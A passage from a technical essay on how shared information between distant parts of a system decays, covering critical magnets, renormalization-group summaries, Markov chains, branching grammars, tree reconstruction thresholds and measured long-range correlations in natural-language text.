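The often-cited result that shared information at a critical point grows as the logarithm of the block size comes from quantum spin chains at absolute zero. This growth violates the area law, which would keep the shared information constant because a block in a chain has two ends however long it is. *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) describes quantum critical systems at zero temperature as the only relevant exceptions to a strict area law among ground states. Wolf and colleagues proved that this logarithmic growth disappears at any temperature above zero.

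The information shared between parts of a classical magnet can also grow logarithmically if we observe only some of its spins. Lau and Grassberger looked only at a single straight line of spins in a large two-dimensional lattice. No thin blanket of spins within the line separates one part from another, because distant parts can influence each other through the unobserved spins. They simulated lattices with up to 65,536 sites on a side and lines of up to 29 spins, and found that the entropy of a critical line contains a term that grows as 0.085 ln n bits, where n is the line's length. The information shared by two adjacent stretches grows at the same rate, or about 0.06 bits each time the length doubles.

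Two neighbouring spins share 0.40 bits, so if the trend continues, two adjacent stretches of 1,000 spins share only about one bit. Yet the two-point information summed over all million pairs with one spin from each stretch is more than 12,000 bits. The sum is so much larger because nearly all the pairs repeat the same information, which is roughly whether that part of the magnet points mostly up or down, much as every toss of the unknown coin reflects the same bias.

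When correlations in a chain decay faster, the information that adjacent blocks share may not grow even logarithmically with their length. *Hidden Quantum Criticality and Entanglement in Quench Dynamics* (2022) considers chains at high temperature in which sites interact directly over long distances, with correlations that fall as 1/r^α. If α is greater than 1, the shared information stays bounded however long the blocks are.

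### Which features of a block matter far away

The edge of a block is an exact summary that works for every question about the outside, at every distance. If the other region is far away, a much smaller summary should be enough. The following heuristic estimate is based on how different quantities scale at the critical point and ignores constant factors.

Suppose two square blocks of side ℓ are a distance r apart, with r much larger than ℓ. The average magnetization of each block has a typical size of ℓ^(−1/8), and the covariance between the two averages is about r^(−1/4), the same as for single spins. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two typical sizes gives a correlation of (ℓ/r)^(1/4). The information the averages share is roughly the square of this correlation, or about (ℓ/r)^(1/2) bits.

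The next feature is the first spatial moment of the magnetization, which measures how much more one side of the block points up than the other. It correlates with the distant block because spins on the near side correlate with that block slightly more strongly than spins on the far side. The difference is smaller than the correlation by a factor of about ℓ/r, so the moment has a correlation of (ℓ/r)^(5/4) with the distant block's average and contributes (ℓ/r)^(5/2).

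A block can also have an unusually high or low energy density, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. At the critical point, correlations in the energy density fall as 1/r². Dividing by typical sizes as before, and ignoring a logarithm, gives a correlation of (ℓ/r)² and a contribution of (ℓ/r)⁴.

| Distance between the blocks | Average magnetization | First spatial moment | Energy density |
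|---|---|---|---|
| 3 block widths | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 block widths | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 100 block widths | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

When two blocks are 100 block widths apart, a summary that records only the average misses about one part in 10,000 of the information they share, whether each block has a thousand spins or a trillion. Even if the average follows a bell curve, one bit recording whether it is positive or negative keeps about 64% of the information when the dependence is this weak. For a fixed tolerated loss and a fixed ratio r/ℓ, the number of quantities in the summary stays the same as the blocks grow, which is a much stronger kind of compactness than the area law provides.

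In a critical magnet, however, the summary is very short only when the blocks are far apart relative to their width, and it lengthens gradually as they get closer. For blocks of width ℓ a distance r apart, each order of spatial moment contributes less than the previous one by a factor of about (ℓ/r)². At 100 block widths, the average and the first moments are enough to keep the loss of shared information to one part in a million. At two block widths, the same accuracy would require about ten orders of moments, along with other features such as the energy density. When the gap is much smaller than the blocks' sides, each stretch of edge about as long as the gap shares separate information with the stretch opposite, so the total information and the number of quantities needed both grow as ℓ/r.

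The single number that best predicts a distant region from a block must depend only on the spins at the block's edge, because once those are known, the interior spins add no information about that region. The plain average over the whole block, used in this estimate, is only a convenient stand-in for that number.

### Finding the best summary by optimization

Since the 1960s, physicists have used the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces small groups of variables with fewer, larger-scale ones. They have usually chosen these block variables by intuition. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, turned the choice into an optimization problem. They took a block of spins, discarded a buffer zone around it, and trained a small neural network to compress the block into a few binary variables that share as much information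 as possible with the environment beyond the buffer. The buffer removes short-range dependence, as does the gap between separated blocks.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained the compression on samples from the two-dimensional Ising model, with one output variable for each block of 2 × 2 spins. Training produced equal weights on all four spins, which gives the block magnetization that physicists had chosen by hand. When they repeated the compression on lattices of 128 × 128 spins near the critical point, they located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated that the exponent governing the divergence of ξ is 1.0 ± 0.15 (the exact value is 1).

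Koch-Janusz and Ringel's second system, the dimer model, is a more demanding test because its relevant variables are harder to guess than the magnetization of a magnet. In this model, dominoes cover a square lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. The variables that matter at long distances look like the components of an electric field, and the mapping that computes them from the arrangement of the dominoes is far from obvious. With blocks of 8 × 8 sites, the trained network produced these fields without access to the mapping. The researchers also added pairs of strongly coupled spins that had no connection to the dominoes or to other pairs. These pairs formed a conspicuous local pattern, but training gave them weights of zero. A standard network of the same type, trained to reproduce the data instead of to predict the environment, extracted different features. What a system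 extracts therefore depends on its training objective, and a system that models a region well doesn't automatically keep what is relevant far away.

Their one-dimensional results show that the average isn't always the right summary. They compared three ways to summarize a long block of an Ising chain in a single variable. Copying one spin at the end of the block captured twice as much information as a majority vote of the two end spins, and the information captured by a majority vote of the whole block shrank towards zero as the block grew. When the correlation length is finite, the interior of a long block carries little information about what lies outside it. In two dimensions, the network's weights also moved to the edge of the block when blocks were larger than 2 × 2, as expected from the screening property.

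These experiments identify the best summary of a given size, but they don't show that this size is enough. Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the number of output variables in advance. To save computing time, they also limited the block, buffer and environment together to a window three times as wide as the block. By the estimate above, the higher moments still matter at that distance. The results support the claim that the average is the leading term, but they don't test whether the other terms disappear rapidly.

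*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) includes a proof that shows why keeping this information is useful. Suppose a chain is divided into blocks that interact only with adjacent blocks, and each block's summary retains everything the block reveals about the chain beyond its immediate neighbours. Then, given one block's summary, the summaries to its left and right are independent, again leaving out the immediate neighbours. The summaries therefore interact only with nearby summaries, just as the original blocks did. The result extends to higher dimensions under mild assumptions. In the terms of the natural abstraction hypothesis, a good set of summaries can replace the detailed description while keeping interactions local.

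Lenggenhager and colleagues point out that a perfect summary, one that retains everything, may not exist if the number and type of summary variables are fixed in advance. They have no general proof of what happens when a summary is only nearly perfect. For the Ising chain, they calculated that retaining more information produces weaker long-range and many-spin interactions among the summaries. This result is encouraging, but the chain has no critical point above absolute zero, so it doesn't establish the effects of an imperfect summary when correlations decay as a power law.

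### Power laws without tuning

A magnet must be at exactly its critical temperature to have power-law correlations at all distances, so they might seem to matter little in practice. For the square-lattice Ising model, a correlation length of 1,000 sites requires a temperature within about 0.06% of the critical value. Power-law correlations across a few millimetres would require holding the temperature to within a few parts in 100 million. Real samples are also finite, and Kadanoff (2011) stresses in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* that sharp phase transitions occur only in infinitely large systems. If critical points were the only source of slow decay in physics, a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably treat them as rare exceptions.

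Power-law correlations can also arise without tuning a temperature. In the dimer model, every covering of the lattice by dominoes is equally likely, so there is no temperature to adjust, yet correlations fall as 1/r². The requirement that each site belong to exactly one domino is enough to produce them.

Phases with a broken continuous symmetry are a more common case. One example is a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction instead of only up or down. Below the critical temperature, the spins line up along a common direction, which could be any direction. Turning all the spins together takes no energy, so turning them gradually over a long distance takes very little, and heat constantly excites these gradual twists. As a result, the spin components perpendicular to the common direction have correlations that fall as 1/r throughout the low-temperature phase, without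 the temperature having to be tuned to a particular value.

Distant blocks again share only a short summary, mainly their average direction. The average directions of two blocks have a correlation of about ℓ/r, so the blocks share information proportional to (ℓ/r)². Each higher moment contributes less by another factor of (ℓ/r)², as in the critical magnet. Slow decay is widespread in these phases because gradual twists take so little energy. This also keeps the shared information simple, since only the smoothest variations survive at long distances.

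Systems held out of equilibrium can also have power-law correlations without tuning if they conserve a quantity. For example, suppose particles hop around a lattice under a steady push in one direction, without appearing or disappearing. An excess of particles in one place can't vanish, so it has to spread out. In equilibrium this needn't create long-range correlations, but with a steady push, density correlations generally fall as 1/r² in two dimensions and 1/r³ in three.

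The exact screening result may not hold in driven systems. The proof of the area law assumes thermal equilibrium with short-range interactions, and a driven system need not have a steady state of that form. *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* reports a case in which the law fails. The spins or particles on a boundary at one moment may then be too few to screen off the inside from the outside. If the motion is local, the boundary's history still screens them off once the system has run long enough that it no longer depends on its starting state. That blanket has to include the boundary at every past moment that still matters, so it can be far larger than a ring of spins at a single moment.

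## Power laws produced by trees with few hidden symbols

In a magnet, a block of spins is independent of its surroundings only when all the spins along its edge are known, and a bigger block has a longer edge. In a tree, knowing a single node is enough, because everything below that node connects to the rest of the tree only through it. Distant parts of a sequence generated by a branching process can therefore have power-law correlations and still share only a few bits.

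Physicists proposed such trees to explain the slow decay of correlations they had measured in text. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2017) proved that a process with a fixed, finite set of internal states cannot produce power-law decay at long distances, but a branching grammar can.

### Why a finite number of states gives exponential decay

If a Markov chain's variables have finitely many possible values and its transition probabilities are the same at every step, those probabilities form a matrix whose rth power gives the probabilities for r steps ahead. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution, the mix of values that the chain settles into. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the factor by which the most persistent departure from that mix shrinks at each step. In the constant relay, λ₂ is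 0.9.

After r steps, the probabilities equal the stationary distribution plus a correction proportional to λ₂^r. Lin and Tegmark put this into a quantity that they call rational mutual information,

I_R = Σ P(a,b)²/(P(a)P(b)) − 1,

where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b. It is never smaller than the mutual information in natural-logarithm units, and it is easier to calculate. The terms proportional to the correction cancel because probabilities must add up to one, so the largest remaining term is proportional to the correction squared. The mutual information therefore falls as |λ₂|^(2r). For the constant relay, this is the factor of 0.81 per step found earlier.

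The proof requires that the chain can get from any value to any other and doesn't cycle through its values with a fixed period. If either condition fails, the information can level off at a constant, as it does for one symbol repeated forever, but it still can't follow a power law. The improving relay does produce a power law, but its flip rate changes from step to step, so no single matrix describes it.

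The result also covers hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state follows a Markov chain and each visible symbol depends only on the current state. The switch and camera are an example. Two visible symbols can't share more information than the hidden states that produced them, so their dependence also decays at least exponentially fast.

These results apply to very long distances, however. Over a limited range, a sum of a few exponentials can closely approximate a power law. *Thermodynamic bounds for diffusion in non-equilibrium systems with multiple timescales* (2022) compares t^(−3/2) with a sum of six exponentials, whose time constants run from 0.01 to 1,000 by factors of ten, and finds that such sums can reproduce power-law decay up to a cut-off time. According to *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, each additional exponential extends the range of good agreement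 by a constant factor, so the number of exponentials needed grows only as the logarithm of the range.

A very small hidden state can produce such a sum. Suppose four switches flip randomly and independently, with correlation times of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. At each step, a machine picks a switch with probability proportional to τ^(−1/4), where τ is the switch's correlation time, and outputs its position but not which switch it is. The correlation between outputs then falls by a factor of 3.3 from distance 1 to 10 and by 3.6 from 10 to 100, whereas an exact r^(−1/2) law would give 3.2 each time. The approximation fails beyond about 1,000 steps. The switches have only 16 joint positions, so past and future outputs share at most four bits of information, even though their correlation is close to a power law from distance 1 to 100.

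### How a tree turns exponential decay into a power law

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the symbol's neighbours. For example, a sentence may become a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and each phrase then expands. A probabilistic context-free grammar also assigns a probability to each rule. In Lin and Tegmark's simplest version, every symbol becomes b new symbols in each round, so L rounds turn one symbol into a text of b^L symbols. These final symbols are the leaves of a tree, and the symbols from earlier rounds are hidden.

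Two leaves depend on each other through their most recent common ancestor. If the leaves are r apart, this ancestor is typically about log_b r levels up, so the path between them has about 2 log_b r edges. The dependence decays exponentially with the length of the path, as it does along a Markov chain. Because that length grows only logarithmically with r, the dependence decays as a power law in r.

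In the simplest case, each symbol is one bit, each node has two children, and each child copies its parent's bit with some chance of error. Let q be the correlation across one edge. Two leaves at distance r then have a correlation of about q^(2 log₂ r). Squaring this, as with any weak correlation, gives the decay of the mutual information:

I(r) ∝ r^(−α), with α = −4 ln q / ln 2.

If each copy flips the bit 5% of the time, as in the constant relay, then q = 0.9 and α ≈ 0.61. The table compares the tree with the relay, with distance counted back from the last leaf.

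| Distance | Edges on the path through the tree | Information in the tree | Information in the constant relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 10 | 8 | 0.14 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 100 | 14 | 0.038 bits | 0.0000000005 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 bits | about 10^(−92) bits |

Each edge of the tree is as noisy as a station in the relay, so the tree retains more information at long distances only because its paths are much shorter.

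The power law describes the average over positions, and some pairs of leaves are exceptions. In a tree with ten levels of branching, the two leaves on either side of the midpoint are next to each other in the text but 20 edges apart in the tree. Lin and Tegmark simulated a binary tree with 10% flips, for which α ≈ 1.29, and the average closely matched their calculation.

Their theorem states only that some context-free grammars produce power laws. The matrix that relates a parent to its child must meet the same two conditions as before. Siblings may depend on each other, as letters in a word do, because this changes only the step just below the common ancestor. The shape of the tree matters more. A grammar that always adds one symbol at a time at the right-hand end produces a lopsided tree, in which the path between two symbols grows in proportion to the distance between them. Its output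 is an ordinary hidden Markov sequence, whose correlations decay exponentially.

### A power law at every sampling temperature

Magnets have power-law correlations at a critical temperature, so researchers have asked whether language models also need a special temperature to produce them. A language model's temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied this question in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, using a grammar simple enough that every next-token probability can be calculated exactly, without training a model.

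Kühn and Rosenow's main grammar uses 16 symbols at every level of a binary tree with ten levels of branching, so each text has 1,024 tokens. They randomly divided the 256 possible pairs of children among the parent symbols, 16 to each, and gave the pairs very unequal probabilities. Each pair belongs to only one parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work upwards from the text and recover every hidden symbol.

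To generate each token of a text, they calculated the probabilities of the next token given all the earlier ones, raised each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescaled them to add up to one, and drew a token. At T = 1 this reproduces the original grammar, and the text becomes more random as T increases.

They generated 20 million texts at each temperature and measured how much information the last token shares with each earlier one. The curve is a staircase, with one step for each level of the tree. A power law fitted the averages of these steps better than an exponential at every temperature they tested, and its exponent α rose smoothly with temperature. They found neither a long-distance plateau, which would indicate an ordered phase like that of a cold magnet, nor a change to exponential decay.

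The binary tree suggests why, since changing the noise changes q, and therefore α, but the path between two leaves still grows as the logarithm of their distance. Kühn and Rosenow offer this only as an interpretation, because rescaling next-token probabilities differs from heating a system of spins.

They also tested grammars that forbid most combinations of children. In these grammars, α levelled off at high temperatures because rescaling a probability of zero leaves it at zero. When they gave the forbidden combinations a total probability of 10%, α kept rising.

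The evidence is weaker at high temperatures. Information below about 10^(−5) bits can't be distinguished from sampling noise, which leaves as few as three steps of the staircase to fit. The fits favored a power law over an exponential most strongly at these temperatures, but three points can't show much about a curve's shape. The experiments also used a tree of fixed shape and measured only pairs of tokens. Other grammars may behave differently. *Random Language Model* (DeGiuli, 2018) studies grammars whose trees vary in shape and reports a transition as the rule weights become more unequal. However, Kühn and Rosenow cite later work that found no sharp transition in that model with a finite vocabulary.

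### Why the two halves share at most four bits

The structure of Kühn and Rosenow's grammar limits how much information longer stretches of text can share, though they did not measure this amount. At T = 1, the root's left child generates the whole left half of the text, and given that child's symbol, the left half is independent of the right half. The symbol is one of 16, so the two halves share at most 4 bits. Each half has 512 tokens and could contain up to 2,048 bits.

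The two halves can depend on each other even when the root's symbol is known, because the grammar chooses the root's two children as a pair.

Cutting the text elsewhere requires more symbols. Any prefix splits into complete subtrees whose sizes are powers of two. For example, a prefix of 700 tokens consists of subtrees with 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4 leaves. Given the six symbols at the top of these subtrees, which take at most 24 bits, the prefix is independent of the rest of the text. A prefix shorter than 1,024 tokens has at most ten such subtrees, so 40 bits are enough at any cut.

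The shared information is even lower, because the rest of the text also splits into complete subtrees and the two sides together never have more than 11. One side therefore has at most five subtrees, which limits the shared information to 20 bits.

A reader can work out the top symbols from the prefix, so they are an exact summary that never exceeds 40 bits. This is also true at other temperatures, because the prefix affects the original next-token probabilities only through those symbols, and rescaling the probabilities doesn't change that. The exponent α does change as the temperature rises.

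If the rules are ambiguous, several hidden symbols could have produced the same leaves. The limits on shared information still hold at T = 1. But the summary must record each hidden symbol's probability, so it stays short only if we round those probabilities, as with the switch and camera.

The number of symbols needed at an arbitrary cut grows as the logarithm of the text's length. A text of about a million tokens needs at most 20 symbols, or 80 bits. With 50,000 kinds of hidden symbol instead of 16, it needs about 310 bits. The summary is compact in the sense that it grows slowly with length, and at the midpoint its size is fixed. Power-law decay of pairwise correlations is therefore no evidence against either version of abstractability.

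The tree alone does not guarantee a small summary. The three-copy sequences of Chen and colleagues also grow layer by layer, but the information their halves share grows as a power of the length. The grammar's 4-bit limit holds because every level uses the same 16 symbols. If the hidden description of a chapter needed much more detail than that of a sentence, the limit would no longer apply.

### When the leaves reveal the root

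Two halves of a text can be independent given a hidden symbol even if nobody can recover that symbol from the text. In the binary tree with 5% flips, the path from the root to any one leaf is a relay with the same flip chance at every step, so in a deep tree a single leaf gives little information about the root. But the tree has many leaves, and their errors are partly independent, so all the leaves together may give much more.

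To see when they do, code the bits as +1 and −1 and add up all the leaves after n levels. If the root is +1, the expected sum is (bq)^n, because there are b^n leaves and each has an average of q^n. Even independent leaves would make the sum fluctuate by about b^(n/2). For the root's influence to stand out in a deep tree, bq must therefore exceed √b, which means that

bq² > 1.

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition, which Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum identified in 1966. Errors near the root affect many leaves at once and never average out, but above the threshold they don't overwhelm the signal. With two children per node and q = 0.9, bq² is 1.62, and the average of all the leaves keeps a correlation of about 0.87 with the root however deep the tree is.

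*Survey*, Mossel's review of how information travels down trees, gives the full result for symmetric binary copying. The leaves retain information about the root at unlimited depth if and only if bq² is greater than 1, and a majority vote of the leaves has the same threshold as the best possible method. One proof that information disappears below the threshold uses the fact that the leaves together can't contain more information about the root than the sum of what each contains individually. That sum is about 0.72(bq²)^n bits, which shrinks to zero as n grows when bq² is below 1.

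In a binary tree, the condition requires q to exceed about 0.71, or fewer than 14.6% flips, which is equivalent to α < 2. Two halves of length N contain on the order of N² pairs of leaves at distances comparable to N, and each pair shares about N^(−α) bits, so the total over all pairs shrinks as N grows if α is above 2. With 20% flips, for example, α is about 2.9. The information shared by pairs still follows a power law, but after 50 levels all the leaves together (about a quadrillion) contain less than 10^(−7) bits about the root.

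For other kinds of copying, the condition with λ₂ in place of q guarantees that the leaves reveal something about the root, but the leaves may do so even when the condition fails. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* proves that the threshold is still exact when the two error rates differ slightly, and also describes a case in which the leaves reveal the root even though λ₂ is zero. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) proves that the threshold is exact for certain processes with three or four symbols if each node has enough children. In Kühn and Rosenow's main grammar, the text determines the root for every value of α.

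For any finite alphabet, however, the condition does determine whether a tally of the leaves is informative about the root. Mossel reports that the symbol counts retain information about the root when b|λ₂|² is above 1 and lose it when it is below 1. Below the threshold, any information that survives is in the arrangement of the leaves. For example, suppose a parent bit of 0 produces 00 or 11 with equal probability, and a parent bit of 1 produces 01 or 10 with equal probability. Each child on its own is then independent of its parent, but working up from the leaves pair by pair still recovers the root. Swapping two leaves with different parents can change the recovered root without changing the tally.

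In Wentworth's example of branching strings, an average can preserve information that individual copies lose. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original and throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. After 20 generations there are about a million pieces, and a typical piece differs from the original length by about 4.5σ. But the average length differs from the original by only about σ, and more generations barely increase that error. Between generations 19 and 20, the average changes by only about 0.001σ. The average therefore comes ever closer to satisfying a deterministic constraint of the kind in the Telephone theorem, although no individual piece does.

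Each new piece has, on average, the full length of the one before it, so the strings don't have to pass a threshold. A noisy bit drifts towards fifty-fifty, which shrinks its signal. The strings' signal would shrink too if each copy kept only a fraction q of its parent's difference from some standard length. The squared error of the average, relative to the signal squared, would then be the sum of σ²/(bq²)^j over all generations j. This sum is finite only if bq² > 1, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition again.

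### Whether sentences have trees of this kind

Syntax may not explain the slow decay in text, even though linguists describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) examined the parse trees of about a million sentences from the Wall Street Journal, after reducing the grammatical labels to eleven categories. Lin and Tegmark's derivation requires information to decay exponentially along the path through the tree, but a power law fitted these trees better. The derivation also requires the distance in words to grow exponentially with path length. English parse trees lean heavily to the right, and the average distance grew only as the path length to the power 0.72.

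The third test bears on the 4-bit argument. In a context-free grammar, once the labels of two separate nodes are known, one node's children are independent of the other's. In the parse trees, the children remained dependent even given the labels, including when the nodes were far apart. A label such as "noun phrase" therefore leaves out information that affects the rest of the sentence. More detailed labels might restore independence but would take more bits. Nakaishi and colleagues found the same three failures in English Wikipedia articles and in a Japanese corpus.

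They also fitted a context-free grammar to the Wall Street Journal trees and generated artificial sentences from it. In these sentences, once a phrase's label is known, its contents are by construction independent of the rest of the sentence. Yet information fell as a power law along the paths through the trees, apparently because the trees were too small for exponential decay to appear. A power law within single sentences is therefore poor evidence for Lin and Tegmark's mechanism. The mechanism could still operate over longer distances, through a hierarchy of paragraphs, sections and chapters, but Nakaishi and colleagues consider existing collections of text annotated at that level too small to test this.

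## How the dependence between two words fades with distance

Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured the dependence between distant letters and words directly in plain text, which is far more plentiful than annotated text. They have consistently reported that the dependence falls off with distance as a power law. How much we can conclude from this depends on how well we can estimate very small amounts of information, and on what other processes would produce a similar curve.

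### Estimating small amounts of information

To estimate two-point mutual information at distance r, one counts how often each symbol occurs and how often each pair of symbols occurs r places apart. These counts give estimates of three entropies, and

I(r) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The estimate tends to be too high. Suppose symbols r places apart are independent, so the true value is zero. The formula gives zero only if every pair occurs exactly as often as the frequencies of its two symbols predict. In a finite text, chance makes some pairs slightly too common and others slightly too rare, and any such deviation makes the estimate positive.

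With K symbols and N observed pairs, the average excess is about (K − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits, as long as every pair is common enough to occur many times. For 26 letters and a space in a text of a million characters, that is about 0.0005 bits. The excess is roughly the same at every distance, while the true information shrinks as distance grows. If the true information at distance r were 0.1/r bits, the excess would be 5% of the true value at distance 10 and five times the true value at distance 1,000. The estimated curve would level off, so distant letters would seem to share far more information than they do.

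Dependence is harder to measure between words than between letters, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, most of which occur rarely or never even in a large collection of books. One remedy is to merge symbols into broader classes, as Nakaishi and colleagues did with their grammatical labels, because finer categories have weaker correlations that are harder to tell from noise.

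Chen and colleagues kept individual tokens and corrected the estimate in two steps. The first uses a formula by Peter Grassberger. The ordinary entropy estimate uses ln n for a pair that occurs n times, and Grassberger's formula replaces ln n with a function that corrects for small counts. The value for a pair seen once drops from 0 to −1.27, while the value for a pair seen a hundred times barely changes. This raises the estimated entropy of pairs and lowers the estimated mutual information.

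This removes only part of the excess. In the second step, Chen and colleagues assume that the rest is the same at every distance, so they fit A·r^(−α) + C to the estimates and subtract the constant C. The original estimates level off at long distances, but the corrected ones lie on a straight line when plotted on two logarithmic axes, as a power law should. Chen and colleagues consider the correction reasonable because one constant straightens the whole curve and because C is at least a hundred times smaller than the smallest pair entropy they measured, 12.5.

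That second comparison is not very reassuring, because a constant a hundred times smaller than 12.5 could still exceed the information two distant tokens share. The straight line is also weaker evidence than it looks, since C is fitted to make the remainder as close as possible to a power law. Pairing tokens from unrelated books would be a more independent check. Their true mutual information is zero, so any other estimate is due to bias.

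### What the measurements found

Ebeling and Pöschel reported in 1994 that the mutual information between letters decays as a power law with distance. In *Critical Behavior from Deep Dynamics*, an earlier version of their paper on grammars, Lin and Tegmark (2016) measured the mutual information between characters in 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, 114 megabytes of French and 27 megabytes of articles from the online magazine Slate. They also measured it between notes in a Bach partita and between bases in human chromosome 5. It fell roughly as a power law in every case, and Lin and Tegmark describe the exponents for natural languages as comparable to 1/2.

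These samples are not equally reliable. The chromosome has about 178 million bases and an alphabet of four, so the bias is far below a millionth of a bit. The partita has only 5,727 notes and an alphabet of twelve, so the uncorrected bias is about 0.015 bits. Lin and Tegmark used an earlier correction by Grassberger, but the long-distance part of the Bach curve still rests on little data. They note that the long-range information seems to come mostly from poems in the French sample and from page-formatting markup similar to HTML in Wikipedia.

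In *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts*, Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti (2012) measured correlations in English versions of ten novels without estimating information. For each novel they made 41 sequences of zeros and ones, with ones marking where a vowel, a particular letter or a particular word occurs. They counted the ones in stretches of length t and measured how much the count varied between stretches. If the occurrences are independent, the variance grows in proportion to t. If their correlation falls as t^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the variance grows faster, as t^(2−β). The variance combines many weak correlations, so it is more stable than an estimate at a single distance.

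They fitted the growth at lengths up to 1% of each book. Doubling their β gives the exponent α, because weak mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation.

| Sequence | β (correlation) | α (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels in *War and Peace* | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Vowels in the nine other novels | 0.39 to 0.82 | 0.78 to 1.64 |
| The letter "e" in *War and Peace* | 0.61 | 1.22 |
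| The word "prince" in *War and Peace* | 0.32 | 0.64 |

All of these exponents are above 1/2. The two sets of measurements needn't conflict, because a measure that covers the whole alphabet is sensitive to whichever feature decays most slowly, including poems and markup. The values for letters are probably also too high. Altmann and colleagues calculate that a letter's correlations reach their final exponent only at long distances, because the letter occurs mostly in words that have little to do with the topic. Even so, the exponents for one simple feature range from 0.78 to 1.64 across ten novels, which makes a universal exponent doubtful.

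Later work has moved from letters to meanings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, found that the average similarity between words falls as a power law with distance, and that translations of a text into several languages have consistent exponents. Chen and colleagues found that the dependence between tokens also decays as a power law in PG19, a collection of books published before 1919, and in Wikipedia. For Wikipedia they could measure this only up to a distance of 256 tokens, because few articles are long enough to measure it at greater distances.

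Researchers have replicated the early finding of slow decay many times, using letters, words, tokens and embeddings, but they have not agreed on an exponent.

### Four explanations of slow decay

The proposed explanations are nested structure, changes of topic, the mixing of different documents, and a critical state that writers maintain. These can all be true at once, but they make different predictions and differ on what distant words would have in common.

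| Explanation | Predicted curve | What distant words share | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested structure | A power law with steps | Labels of the sections that contain both | Compare pairs within a section and across its edge at equal distance |
| Drift or bursts of topic | Exponential for one time scale, close to a power law for many | Current topics and how recently each appeared | Shuffle the gaps between uses of a word |
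| Mixed documents | A plateau as long as the documents | The kind of document | Subtract each document's own averages |
| A critical state | A power law whose range grows with the text | Depends on the model | Change how people write and see whether the power law breaks down |

Nested structure is the explanation with the clearest mathematics, since correlations that decay exponentially with distance along a tree can decay as a power law with distance in the text. However, grammar alone cannot be the cause. *Quantifying origin and character of long-range correlations in narrative texts* (2014) points out that the range of grammar is essentially one sentence, while correlations between words extend much farther. Sentence trees also lack the properties that the derivation needs. The remaining candidate is the hierarchy of paragraphs, sections and chapters, which is untested.

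Montemurro and Pury (2002), in *Long-range fractal correlations in literary corpora*, found long-range correlations even in a 1913 edition of Webster's abridged dictionary, which has no plot and no chapters in the usual sense. The correlations disappeared when they shuffled the entries. Shuffling leaves the wording inside each entry unchanged, so the correlations come from the order of the entries. Correlations can evidently decay slowly in a text without a narrative, as long as similar passages are near each other.

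The evidence for topics is more direct. Altmann and colleagues shuffled the gaps between successive uses of "prince" in *War and Peace*, which keeps the lengths of the gaps but destroys their order. The long-range correlations hardly changed, so they must come mainly from the lengths. The word appears many times in some scenes and then not at all for long stretches. The standard deviation of its gaps is 3.86 times their mean, compared with 1 for a word scattered at random.

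The gaps between occurrences of the letter "e", by contrast, are slightly more regular than random ones, with a ratio of 0.83, and shuffling them removes the letter's long-range correlations. Altmann and colleagues attribute this to letters inheriting correlations from words. Each "prince" contains an "e", so the letter becomes slightly more common wherever the word clusters. Other words fill the long gaps with their own e's, which hides the bursts but leaves the slow rise and fall in frequency. They also prove that if a letter has long-range correlations, at least one of the sequences it is made of, such as a word that contains it, must have correlations that last at least as long. This would explain why researchers find slow decay even in something as crude as the pattern of vowels.

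Bursts can produce an exact power law in a simple model. The gaps between uses of a word are independent, and the probability of a gap of length τ falls as τ^(−μ), with μ between 2 and 3. The correlation between uses then falls with exponent β = μ − 2. Although this correlation has no characteristic length, the time since the last use is a complete summary of the word's past for predicting its future uses. If most slow decay in text comes from bursts of this kind, a summary would need about one number per active topic, whatever the exponent.

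The exponents are consistent across translations, which also suggests that the dependence between distant words comes from topics rather than grammar or spelling. A translator changes nearly every letter and much of the syntax, but usually keeps the order of topics.

Mixing different kinds of documents keeps the information two words share from falling to zero with distance. If half of a collection is in English and half in Japanese, any word reveals the language of its document, so any two words in the same document share at least one bit at every distance. Differences in genre, author and period have the same effect, but weaker. Lin and Tegmark show more generally that if a process is made of m separate parts that never interact, the information levels off at the entropy of the choice between them, which is at most log₂ m bits.

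Documents in real collections also vary in length. If they are joined end to end, the plateau ends sooner in short documents than in long ones, and averaging over many lengths can produce a gradual decline that looks like a power law. Mixing must therefore contribute to any measurement that pools documents, but it can't explain the correlations within a single novel, which is only one document.

### A critical state maintained by writers

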